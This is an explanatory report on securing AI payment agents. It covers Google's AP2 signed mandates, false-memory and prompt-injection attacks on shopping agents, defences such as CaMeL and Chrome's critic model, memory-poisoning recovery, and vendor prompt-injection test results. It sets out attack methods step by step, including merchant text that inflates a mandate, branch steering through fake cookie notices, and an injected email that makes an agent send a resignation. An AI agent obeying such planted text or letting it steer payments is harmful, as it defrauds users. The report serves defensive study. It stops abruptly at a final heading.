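PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to supply this information through mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The signature shows whether anyone has changed a mandate since the user approved it, but not whether the terms came from the user or from a false memory that the agent relied on when drafting them.

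### What each mandate contains

Google released v0.2, the current version of AP2, in April 2026. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* gives duties to the shopping agent, the merchant and three other parties. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods. A payment processor collects money for the merchant. A trusted surface is a screen, for example in a wallet app, that shows the user the terms and obtains approval. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and every party must run its checks in ordinary code.

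The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the payment mandate covers the money. Each has an open form, which sets limits before the agent chooses an order, and a closed form, which authorises one finished order.

| Mandate | Who signs | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | The user, on the trusted surface | Acceptable shops, products and quantities | The merchant |
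| Open payment | The user, on the trusted surface | Limits such as an amount range, allowed payees, payment methods and dates | The credential provider and, where involved, the card network |
| Closed checkout | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The order signed by the merchant, and its hash | The merchant |
| Closed payment | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The payee, exact amount, payment method and the same hash | The credential provider, card network and payment processor |

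A hash is a short code computed from the order, and any change to the order produces a different code. The merchant compares the hash in the checkout mandate with its latest version of the order. The credential provider checks the payment mandate before it releases a payment token, and the processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The bank that issued the card then approves or declines the transaction as usual. The bank may also receive the payment mandate, but AP2 doesn't require it.

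The user can sign with a digital credential they hold, or the agent's developer can sign with its own key after obtaining the user's approval through its trusted surface. The second arrangement is simpler, but the merchant and the credential provider must trust the developer that the user approved.

### Approving an order now or setting limits for later

If the user is present at checkout, the trusted surface shows the finished order and the user approves both closed mandates. The agent's memory may have influenced which shop and shoes appear, but the user can still object to them before paying.

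The user can also give a standing instruction. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100:

1. The agent drafts open mandates containing the limits, and the user approves them on the trusted surface.
2. The user leaves, and the agent looks for an order that fits.
3. The merchant signs the order, and the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so nobody without it can use them.
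4. The merchant and the credential provider compare the closed mandates with the limits. If either cannot tell whether the order fits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the order directly.

All the limits are optional, and an open payment mandate with no list of payees accepts any payee. But a well-drafted mandate can be strict: for an electricity bill, the user could allow one payment a month, up to twelve times, to one named company and for an amount within a set range. If the mandate named the correct company when the user signed it, a false payee that entered the agent's memory in June could not collect July's payment under that mandate.

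### Running shoes under $100

Suppose a user authorises an agent to buy running shoes for under $100 from either of two shops. The agent's memory falsely describes a third seller as the user's favourite shoe shop. That seller takes payments and sends nothing.

If the agent tries to pay the fraudulent seller $95, the credential provider finds that the seller is not on the list and refuses to release a token. A charge of $140 fails because of the amount. If a seller raises the total from $95 to $99 after the agent has signed, the hash no longer matches, and the agent would have to sign a new pair of closed mandates.

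The table compares this mandate with two weaker ones, assuming that everyone except the fraudulent seller follows the specification.

| Attempted purchase | List of two real shops | No list of payees | Fraudulent seller added to the list before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent seller charges $140 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Fraudulent seller charges $95 | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
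| A real shop charges $95 when a $60 pair would do | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The limit on products gives little protection against a dishonest merchant, because the merchant itself checks it. The documentation of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for orders between agents and shops, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. The credential provider normally receives only the hash of the order, so it would not notice if the order listed the wrong shoes.

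A second $95 purchase is also harder to rule out than a single $140 one. Under AP2, the agent should not sign overlapping orders under the same open mandate, but payment companies may reject such orders and don't have to. A fraudulent seller would still need a way to accept the shopper's payment method, and a shopper who paid by card could dispute the charge when no shoes arrived.

### A false payee inserted before the user signs

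The shopping agent drafts the mandate, so a false memory can affect the limits themselves. When the user asks for shoes, the agent may look up where the user likes to shop, find the fraudulent seller and add it to the list of allowed payees. The trusted surface then displays this list accurately. AP2 requires an identifier and a name for each payee but makes the web address optional, and a user who expects to see shoe shops may not question a plausible name before approving the list with a fingerprint.

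Every later check on the payee now helps the attacker. The credential provider finds the fraudulent seller on the signed list and releases the token. If that seller is the only one listed, the provider will refuse a payment to a real shop.

The records would then be accurate evidence that the user approved this seller, which could weaken the user's case in a dispute. They wouldn't show how the seller got onto the list. AP2's mandate formats have no standard field for the agent's memory or for the user's original request, although developers can add their own fields. As with the reported ElizaOS theft, an investigator would have to look for the cause in the agent's stored history.

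Wagner and Mushahwar, who advise companies on payment disputes, describe a related case in which an agent stays within budget but buys running shoes the customer would never have chosen. They recommend checking whether a company's record-keeping rules cover the agent's logs as well as its mandates. If the agent's memory has been corrupted, the logs matter more than the mandate, because the mandate may be entirely valid.

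### Security tests of AP2

AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on the signed limits to keep the worst results "strictly bounded". Three studies from 2026 examined what an attacker can do within those limits or before they are set. None of them planted a false memory in one task and tested its effect in a later one.

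In the earliest study, *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and Zhu (2026) built a shopping agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hostile text in product information changed product rankings in every attempt, and direct prompt injection exposed data from another account in 20% of attempts. The study was small. A later paper describes it as ten trials of a single task, buying basketball shoes. If the 20% means two trials out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 51%.

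That later paper ran much larger tests. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, placed text in the product descriptions that a merchant controls and tested three attacks on the low-cost Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default:

- Instructions to look up another user's payment methods succeeded in 90% of attempts.
- Instructions to build an order that differed from what the user had seen succeeded in 56%.
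- A factual claim, for instance about stock, made the agent choose a more expensive product in 73.3%.

The factual claim is the closest to a false memory because it contains no instruction that the model could refuse. It worked to some extent on all 17 Google models tested and on Google's consumer assistant. One of two models from other companies largely resisted it, and the claim succeeded only 1.2% of the time. A shopper has no easy way to find out whether a particular agent resists such claims.

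Louck and colleagues also found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no limits in its mandates. This is less serious because the user is supposed to approve the exact order, but it means the main safeguard against a bad choice is the user reading the order carefully. The first attack is harder to contain because the agent looks up payment methods before any order or mandate exists.

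The proposed defence ties each lookup to the current user's session and each item in the order to the listing the user saw. In the paper's own tests, it blocked the first two attacks without false alarms. It could not block the third, because the more expensive product really was on sale at the listed price. The defence therefore asks the user to confirm any spending that the signed request did not cover.

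Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed v0.2 itself. They listed 48 threats and built five demonstrations on their own test system. In one, a user asked for a camera costing at most $50:

1. A software update had weakened the rule that one part of the agent used to compare draft mandates with the user's request.
2. The merchant's terms claimed that a $50 purchase might need authorisation for up to $80, and its price tool returned that range without naming a payee.
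3. The agent drafted a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on the payee. The weakened check let it through.
4. The trusted surface presented the extra $30 and the open choice of payee as normal room for checkout, and the user approved.
5. The merchant charged $80 for the same camera.

No signature failed, and the final price was within the signed limit. The false information came from the merchant, but a false memory could cause the same kind of error in step 3. The attack also needed the weakened rule and a user who accepted the explanation, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often real users would approve.

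In another demonstration, a criminal with a stolen card ran their own shopping agent. In AP2's reference software, the agent could write its own risk information, including a false claim that the cardholder had already passed an extra identity check. The payment processor accepted the claim and skipped the one-time code. Aviv and colleagues recommend accepting risk information only if an authorised party has signed it.

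For the camera attack, they recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, state when there is no payee restriction, and reject a maximum above the user's limit. Checking against the limit would help only if the trusted surface got the limit directly from the user. If the agent supplied it, both numbers could be corrupted.

### The Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI–Stripe schemes

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly establishes the agent's identity. The agent signs its requests so that a merchant can tell an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot. In the shoe example, an approved agent with a false memory would pass this check.

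Mastercard Agent Pay gives a registered agent a limited payment credential, a token that stands in for the card number. The merchant never needs the real number, and Mastercard can recognise which agent is paying. According to Louck and colleagues, Mastercard's separate scheme for the user's intent, Verifiable Intent, produces proof of what the user authorised for use in a later dispute, but does not prevent a bad purchase.

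OpenAI and Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online comparison, describes it as connecting a language model directly to a merchant's checkout and Stripe's payment system. Its credential, the SharedPaymentToken, restricts a payment to a particular seller, amount and period. A seller who received a token for $95 could not use it to take $140, and a thief could not spend it at another shop. But if a false memory led the agent to request a token for a fraudulent seller, the token would be valid for that seller and the restriction would not prevent the payment.

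A merchant can combine these methods, since it might want to know both which agent is calling and what the user allowed. A limited credential reduces the damage from a stolen card number whether or not the agent's memory has been corrupted.

### What the banks asked for in September 2026

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America and other banks called for stronger safeguards on shopping agents. ConsumerAffairs, citing Reuters, reports that they want clearer disclosure when AI takes part in a transaction, more transparency about how agents make decisions, and better protection of customers' information.

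AP2 partly meets the request for disclosure. When the user is absent, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key, so the merchant and the credential provider can tell that an agent completed the purchase. When the user is present, signals to the bank that an agent is involved are optional. An agent that types card details into an ordinary website, a practice the banks specifically complain about, sends no mandate.

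The standards are weakest on transparency about decisions. A mandate records the limits and the order, but not why the agent preferred one seller or which memory it consulted. The banks also worry that agents may steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. AP2 can prevent this if the user restricts the mandate to a particular credit card.

AP2 does more to protect customers' information. It separates order details from payment details, and the agent reveals only the limits that a particular check requires, so a shop need not see which other shops the user approved. However, these protections start with the mandates, and the attack that looked up another user's payment methods happened before that stage. AP2 also leaves rules on record-keeping and disputes to others, so it doesn't specify whom a customer should contact when a purchase goes wrong.

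### Adoption

AP2 launched with more than sixty partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a chapter in an online book. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. AP2 therefore has wide support, but a company can join a launch without processing payments through the protocol.

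Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test in 2026, and Google's public software covered only part of the protocol. Private trials may exist, but the study is a good reason not to assume that an agent's purchases already carry mandates. Under UCP, AP2 mandates become active only if both the shop and the shopping platform declare support for them. If an agent fills in a website's usual payment form, AP2 does not check the payee or the amount.

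## Designs that keep untrusted text away from sensitive actions

AP2 compares a payment with limits the user has signed, but a false memory may already have influenced those limits. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, applies its protection earlier by setting the agent's sequence of actions before the agent reads any untrusted text. It then tracks where each piece of data came from. Google's Chrome browser uses a looser design, in which the agent still chooses actions while it reads web pages, but other software checks those actions. Both designs mainly target hostile text the agent reads during the current task. Whether they also stop a false memory depends on how the software stores and reloads that memory.

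### Paying a bill with CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides an agent's work between two language models and an ordinary program. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short piece of code, but never sees web pages or emails. The quarantined model extracts specific details from the untrusted text but cannot use tools. The program, called an interpreter, runs the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it.

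An electricity bill payment would work like this:

1. The user asks the agent to pay the latest bill. The privileged model writes a plan to open the bill, extract the amount and the account number, and send the money.
2. The interpreter fetches the bill, and the quarantined model extracts £84.20 and an account number. The interpreter labels both as coming from the bill.
3. Before the transfer, the interpreter runs a security policy, a piece of ordinary code that inspects the payment details and their labels and then allows or refuses the payment.

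Suppose hostile text on the bill tells the agent to change the user's password as well. The plan has no such step, and the model that wrote the plan never reads the text, so nothing happens. If the text instead supplies a new account number, the plan stays the same, but the quarantined model may return the attacker's number as the payee. Only the security policy can now stop the payment. Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable rule in formal logic:

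AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and a tainted value is one from an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount came from untrusted text, so the interpreter blocks the payment to the attacker.

However, this strict rule would also block payment to the real electricity company, because the genuine account number comes from the bill too, and a label only records where a number came from, not whether it is correct. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as blocking an altered recipient address, but that protection depends on a policy like this one. To pay the bill under the strict rule, the agent would need a payee and an amount from a trusted source, such as the user's request or a list of payees the user has already confirmed. Otherwise, the software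 has to ask the user.

### Security and completed tasks

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, the framework CrAIBench was based on. In *AgentSys* (2026), attacks on an unprotected agent running GPT-4o mini succeeded 30.66% of the time. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack fell from 63.54% to 29.97%.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, without attacks, using a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks. Its policies blocked the plan in at least six other banking tasks. Some of the remaining failures came from the model rather than CaMeL's protections, since 22 of the 97 plans would not have achieved what the user wanted.

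Comparisons of task completion under attack can make defences look worse than they are if they count impossible tasks as failures. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker's text has replaced the information needed to pay it, so no defence could complete the payment.

The best evidence for more recent models comes from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which tested systems where a coordinating agent gives work to specialised agents, each protected by CaMeL. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The effect varied widely by model. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, while attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without it and 0.5% with it. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by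 an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This loss therefore seems to shrink as models improve, but it remains substantial.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security policies. Their results measure how well a fixed plan prevents unrequested actions, but not how often a false payee would get through or how many genuine payments a policy would block.

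The few attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. The coordinating agent copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions for a second agent, which treated those instructions as a user's request and planned accordingly. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. When they sent untrusted values through a separate channel that the second agent's planner cannot read, no attacks succeeded, but task completion fell by another 3.2 points on average.

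Another limitation of CaMeL is that its policies apply to each tool call separately. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs, so a rule can require one step to come before another. The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans, some of which skipped a required check or human approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, as they had expected. For a bill payment, a similar rule could reject any plan that sends the money before checking the payee.

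### Fixed plans on changing web pages

AgentDojo gives its agents tools with a clear purpose, such as sending money. A web agent often has only clicks and keystrokes, whose effects depend on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a hostile website. A policy therefore cannot sensibly allow or forbid a click without taking its target into account. A planner that never sees the screen must also prepare for cookie notices, expired logins and unexpected layouts.

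Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL by having the planner write instructions for many possible screens in advance. At each step, a quarantined model describes the current screen, the software checks the description against a condition in the plan, and the agent follows the matching branch. These plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo.

The researchers report that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. For that figure, they used 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection, and counted a task as completed if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the protected agent completed 28% of the tasks. Retrying is little help when paying a bill, because a failed attempt may already have sent the money.

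The fixed plan also leaves a weakness that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their example, the plan includes closing any cookie notice, and an attacker puts a fake notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model finds the fake notice, and the agent's click opens the attacker's site. The attacker has changed where a planned click lands without adding a new action. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) identifies the same problem. Foerster and colleagues expect attacks on a specific plan, such as a transfer of funds, to be harder because the attacker would have to coordinate several deceptions.

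One possible safeguard is to check who supplied a button before the agent clicks it. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes a design in which code outside the model carries out each step and asks the user before the agent acts on anything from a third party. An advertisement with a fake cookie notice would normally count as third-party content.

Another approach avoids clicks where possible. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built Baya, an agent that writes a complete program before it opens the live website. The program uses a documented list of what the site can do, such as searching for a product or adding it to the basket. If the program fails, the model receives only restricted error information and can repair the code without reading the page.

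Baya completed 77.8% of 581 web tasks. An ordinary agent completed 55.1% with a browser alone and 66.7% when it could also use the sites' programming interfaces. In WASP, a test of prompt injection on websites, no attacks on Baya succeeded, while 25.5% and 16.2% of attacks on the two ordinary agents did. A fixed plan therefore need not reduce the number of tasks completed if the planner knows exactly what the site can do. Baya averaged 327 seconds per task, while the ordinary agents averaged 60 and 87.

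The greater difficulty is that Chow and colleagues wrote the lists of operations by hand. They inspected each test site, corrected its documentation and added functions that its programming interface lacked. A bank or a large shop could publish such a list for its own site, but nobody is likely to write one for every small electricity supplier. Baya also can't handle a request to find an email from the user's boss and follow its instructions, because the steps would have to come from the email.

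Chow and colleagues exclude attacks that change the result of a task without adding actions, such as a seller getting the agent to buy a counterfeit. Altering the account number on a bill is the same kind of attack. Baya's 0% therefore means that hostile text added no actions in this test, but it doesn't show that the agent would pay the right company.

### Google's design for Chrome

Chrome's agent keeps reading pages as it decides what to do, so it doesn't need a complete plan or a list of each site's functions. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes several layers of protection around the agent.

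A second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the web content that prompted it, so hostile text on a page cannot reach it directly. If the user asked to pay an electricity bill and the agent proposes opening their medical records, the critic can veto the action and tell the agent to try something else. After repeated vetoes, the agent can return control to the user.

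A payment to the wrong account is harder for the critic to detect because the user did ask to pay a bill. Parker does not say whether the description includes the account number. Even if it does, the critic would need a trusted record of the right number to detect the substitution.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent may use during a task. In the full design, the agent can read some sites but not act on them, and can do both on others. A separate check that is not exposed to web content decides whether a new site is relevant to the task. The browser hides embedded pages from the agent if they come from unrelated sites, so the agent would not see a hostile advertisement in one of them. Parker reports that Google initially released a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

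The third layer is a set of confirmation steps. Chrome checks sites against a fixed list and asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive one, such as a bank. It also asks before logging in with a saved password, which the model cannot access directly. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask for permission or let the user finish. Parker describes the checks behind these pauses as a mixture of fixed rules and models, so some may depend on a model classifying an action as sensitive.

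*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same main protections, but presents the pause as a firmer requirement: Chrome must get human approval before any high-stakes action. It does not mention whether Chrome now keeps the separate list of read-only sites.

Chrome with Gemini did best in Zenity's tests but still acted on false browsing history. In early 2026, after Parker's article, it also read an embedded page from another site in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests. This may be because the first version of the site limits was simpler, or because the researchers used a part of Gemini that the limits didn't cover. Both independent groups tested the whole browser, so their results don't show how often the critic makes a mistake, and neither Parker nor Berschadski gives a figure.

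*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive operations, whereas once a task had started, Perplexity's Comet continued without asking. Perplexity later made Comet ask more often.

SOPGuard, a system by Wang and colleagues, combines limits between sites with labels like CaMeL's. It labels data with its source site and keeps the label when the agent rewrites or summarises the data. If the agent is about to enter the data on a different site, SOPGuard stops and prompts the user. In their tests, it eliminated unauthorised transfers between sites, completed about as many tasks as the unprotected browser, and added 2–6% to the running time. It would catch an agent copying the user's email into a stranger's form. But it would not prompt the user if a false account number appeared on the same site as the payment form, because the labels would match.

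### Applying these designs to memory

CaMeL's privileged model, which plans the task, is protected only if everything it reads is trustworthy. A developer might give it the user's consolidated memory so that it knows, for example, which company supplies the electricity. If part of that memory came from a hostile page, the model would read the attacker's text, and every later step would follow a corrupted plan. This would be boundary laundering, because untrusted text from one month's task would be treated as trusted in the next.

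Each memory must keep its provenance label when the software saves and reloads it. Summaries also need a rule for choosing their label, because they combine material from several sources. In CaMeLoT, a value that depends on several others gets the label of the least trusted one. Under that rule, a summary that combines the user's message with a web page would count as untrusted. The agent could still use it to suggest a restaurant, but a payment policy would reject an account number taken from it. Over time, much of an agent's memory might become untrusted, so important facts such as confirmed payees are better stored separately.

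Chrome's protections would also need to account for memory, because a false payee could get past its limits on sites just as it could get past site-by-site approval in the ChatGPT extension. Parker mentions checks on information from tools and other sources besides web pages, but does not discuss long-term memory.

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) presents one implementation of these ideas. The open-source software provides a common format for storing and retrieving agent memories and supports five storage systems. Each entry can include a source, a confidence level and an expiry date.

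A developer can require approval before a new memory takes effect. The software shows a reviewer how the entry would change stored memory, and the agent cannot retrieve the entry until the reviewer accepts it. If the entry contained a new account number, the reviewer would see that it conflicts with the old one. However, approval is off by default, and the source field is optional. The review screen can also start approving certain kinds of memory automatically after the reviewer has accepted them several times. This saves work, but an attacker's entry might be approved automatically if it resembles earlier harmless ones.

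Keeping memories from different tasks separate reduces the need to judge whether each memory is safe. If the agent cannot retrieve shopping memories while it is using the bank's website, a seller's text cannot influence a payment through them. For a sensitive task, the developer could give the agent only the user's request and the confirmed payees. The agent would lose some useful knowledge, such as the user's habit of paying early in the month, but the user could state that in the request.

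Expiry limits how long a false memory can do harm. Memorywire can remove entries based on age, type, low confidence or lack of recent use. Removing unused entries would not help against a false payee for the electricity bill that the agent retrieves every month. Removing everything older than 30 days would eventually delete the false payee, but also the genuine one. An attacker who needs only one payment may succeed before either rule applies.

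### Recovery after poisoning

A user who discovers a false memory needs to remove it and anything derived from it without erasing everything else. Memorywire's recovery tool deletes entries from untrusted sources and can set aside suspicious entries from trusted sources for a person to review. The user can preview the changes and, by default, reverse the deletions.

Munirathinam tested recovery with his own benchmark, PurgeBench, which puts 30 hostile entries into a memory store. Each recovery method receives a score based on three measures, each from 0 to 1:

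RC = HarmonicMean(ER, UR) × RR

ER is the share of hostile memory removed, UR is how much useful memory remains, and RR measures whether the hostile content stays removed. The harmonic mean is low if either of its two values is low, so a method that deletes everything or nothing scores zero.

Deleting entries by source scored 0.64, the best of the seven methods tested. It removed direct attacks, dormant ones, false procedures and "laundered" entries. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036. Like the detectors tested on CrAIBench, they are weak against plausible false memories.

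None of the automatic methods that preserved useful memory could remove poison mixed into a legitimate memory from a trusted source. For example, an entry might correctly record that the user pays the electricity bill on the third of each month, but also contain an instruction to use the attacker's account. Deleting the entry would remove the instruction but also lose the correct date. Memorywire therefore sets such entries aside for review, but it finds them by looking for text that resembles an instruction, so it might miss an entry that states the false account number as a plain fact.

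These results come from one small benchmark by Munirathinam, who also wrote the software, and the scores would probably be lower if source labels were missing or wrong. He acknowledges that a trusted agent can still save hostile text after a prompt injection. He also ran the benchmark on only one storage system. He presents the recovery tool as working with all five, but he found in compatibility tests that Cognee does not let outside software delete individual entries. A Cognee user could mark a false payee for deletion and still have it in memory.

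### What the confirmation screen should show

If neither the plan nor the labels can establish the right payee, the user has to decide. A confirmation step helps only if the user sees the actual payment details. An agent with a false memory may mistakenly describe a transfer as "your electricity bill, £84.20" while the payment form contains the attacker's account number.

The software that sends the payment should take the account number and amount from the transaction itself, display them on a screen the agent does not control, and cancel the approval if either changes. Showing only the company name is not enough, because a false memory can combine the right name with the wrong account. The screen could also use the bank's payment records, rather than the agent's memory, to warn users when they have never paid the account before.

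In Parker's example of a T-shirt purchase, Chrome's agent stops at the payment page and asks the user to complete the final step. This is safer than approving the agent's summary, because the user can read the shop's own page. But if the agent has already filled in a bank transfer form with an attacker's account number, the user still has to notice that the number on the page is wrong. Parker does not explain where Chrome gets the payee and amount shown in its other confirmation messages.

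Frequent requests may make users less attentive. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) warn of prompt fatigue, in which people approve security messages without reading them. They cite a 2016 article on security fatigue but don't measure how often this happens with AI agents. The banking results from Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that a strict policy could produce many requests. If CaMeL had asked the user each time it blocked a plan, it would have interrupted more than a third of the tasks, all of them free of attacks.

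Tallam and Miller propose matching the level of approval to the risk. The agent could read public information after a basic check, and would ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change something in the user's own files. Wire transfers and other irreversible actions would need full checks and more than one proof of identity. This would reduce interruptions, but users can prove who they are without having read the account number.

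The technical tests of these designs mostly don't measure how closely users check what they approve. SOPGuard, for example, treats a transfer as authorised once the user approves it. A useful experiment would have people approve genuine payments for several weeks, then change one account number and record how many still approve. It could compare a screen that shows only the agent's summary with one that shows the transaction and warns about a new payee.

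## What prompt-injection tests can show about safety

Fixed plans and confirmation screens still leave some decisions to the model, so users' safety partly depends on how often the model follows instructions in hostile text. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that with its strongest safeguards on, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats this as a possible solution to the problem. The result is a large improvement on earlier models, but 129 scenarios are too few to show that attacks almost never work, and none of them involved memory from an earlier session.

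### Current figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's browser test used environments that the model had not seen in training. Professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote the hostile text, and software checked whether each attack worked. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent would always read this text. The percentages therefore apply only to cases where the agent encounters an attack, which happens much less often than visiting a web page.

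The safeguards in the successful test, called auto mode, have two layers that an attack must get past. Probes flag hostile text in incoming material, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic compared auto mode with the model without safeguards, but Claude Cowork, the product it tested, always uses at least the probes. Results for a customer who leaves auto mode off would probably fall between those two.

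The table gives these figures along with those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Opus 5 results are for the model with extended reasoning turned on.

| Model and test | Size of the test | Did the attackers adapt? | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts at each | Yes | No safeguards: 3.70% of attempts, in 11 scenarios. Auto mode: none |
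| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer through its screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | Yes | No safeguards: 0.54% of attempts, in 1 scenario. Probes: 0.25%, in 1 scenario |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | Yes, but against earlier models | No safeguards: 0.56% of attempts, in 13 scenarios. Probes: 0.18%, in 4 scenarios |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 attacks | No, the set was fixed | With safeguards: 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
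| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's automated attacker | Not reported | Not stated | 0.21% on average, safeguards not specified |

OpenAI gives no separate figure for browsers. Its Gray Swan result combines coding, computer use and other tools, and covers harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments. Google's descriptions of the protections in Chrome give no attack success rate.

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the models because the developers tested against different attacks. Gray Swan, a security company that runs red-teaming competitions, supplied Anthropic and OpenAI with different sets. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. One developer's figures can also mislead when the test changes. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic measured an 8.0% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards.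 In the newer test, the rate against the later Opus 4.8 was 31.5%. The rate may be higher only because the newer attacks were better.

Results from programming tasks are also a poor guide to web agents. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 5 did far better, but a gap between tasks remains. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), most of the remaining weakness that Gray Swan's benchmark found in Claude Haiku 5.5 was in screen-based work.

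Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

No test in the table has the agent save hostile text, end the session and encounter it again in a later task. The tests therefore don't show whether safeguards such as auto mode would catch a false payee loaded from memory.

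### OpenAI's automated attacker

Human red-teamers are slow and expensive, so OpenAI also trains language models to attack its agents. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how it built one for its former AI browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives a reward for success:

1. The attacking model writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator.
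2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before it commits to a final version.
4. Training rewards the attacks that work, so the model gets better at finding them.

The record gives the attacking model much more information than a pass or fail result would. Outsiders do not see the agent's private reasoning, so OpenAI has an advantage over real criminals. The method also suits attacks that take many steps, such as a bank transfer, where success is clear only at the end. OpenAI says its attacker could direct an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

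In one demonstration, the attacker placed a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against this kind of attack and released the improved version to Atlas users.

A newer automated attacker, GPT-Red, produced the last figure in the table. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, its indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time on Astra. Part of the improvement may be specific to GPT-Red, because OpenAI used it both to train and to test Astra. OpenAI did take half of its fixed test prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden help from a model, from an attacker that had supplied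 no training data, but it does not describe a similar check for prompt injection. The Gray Swan result, which fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, is better evidence that the improvement extends to attacks that other people wrote.

In the Atlas post, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and advised organisations to concentrate on reducing its impact, Tech Digest reports. For a payment agent, that could mean using a separate account with little money in it. OpenAI also advises users to give narrow instructions, because a request to read all new emails and do whatever is necessary leaves hostile text more room to influence the agent.

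### How 12 defences failed

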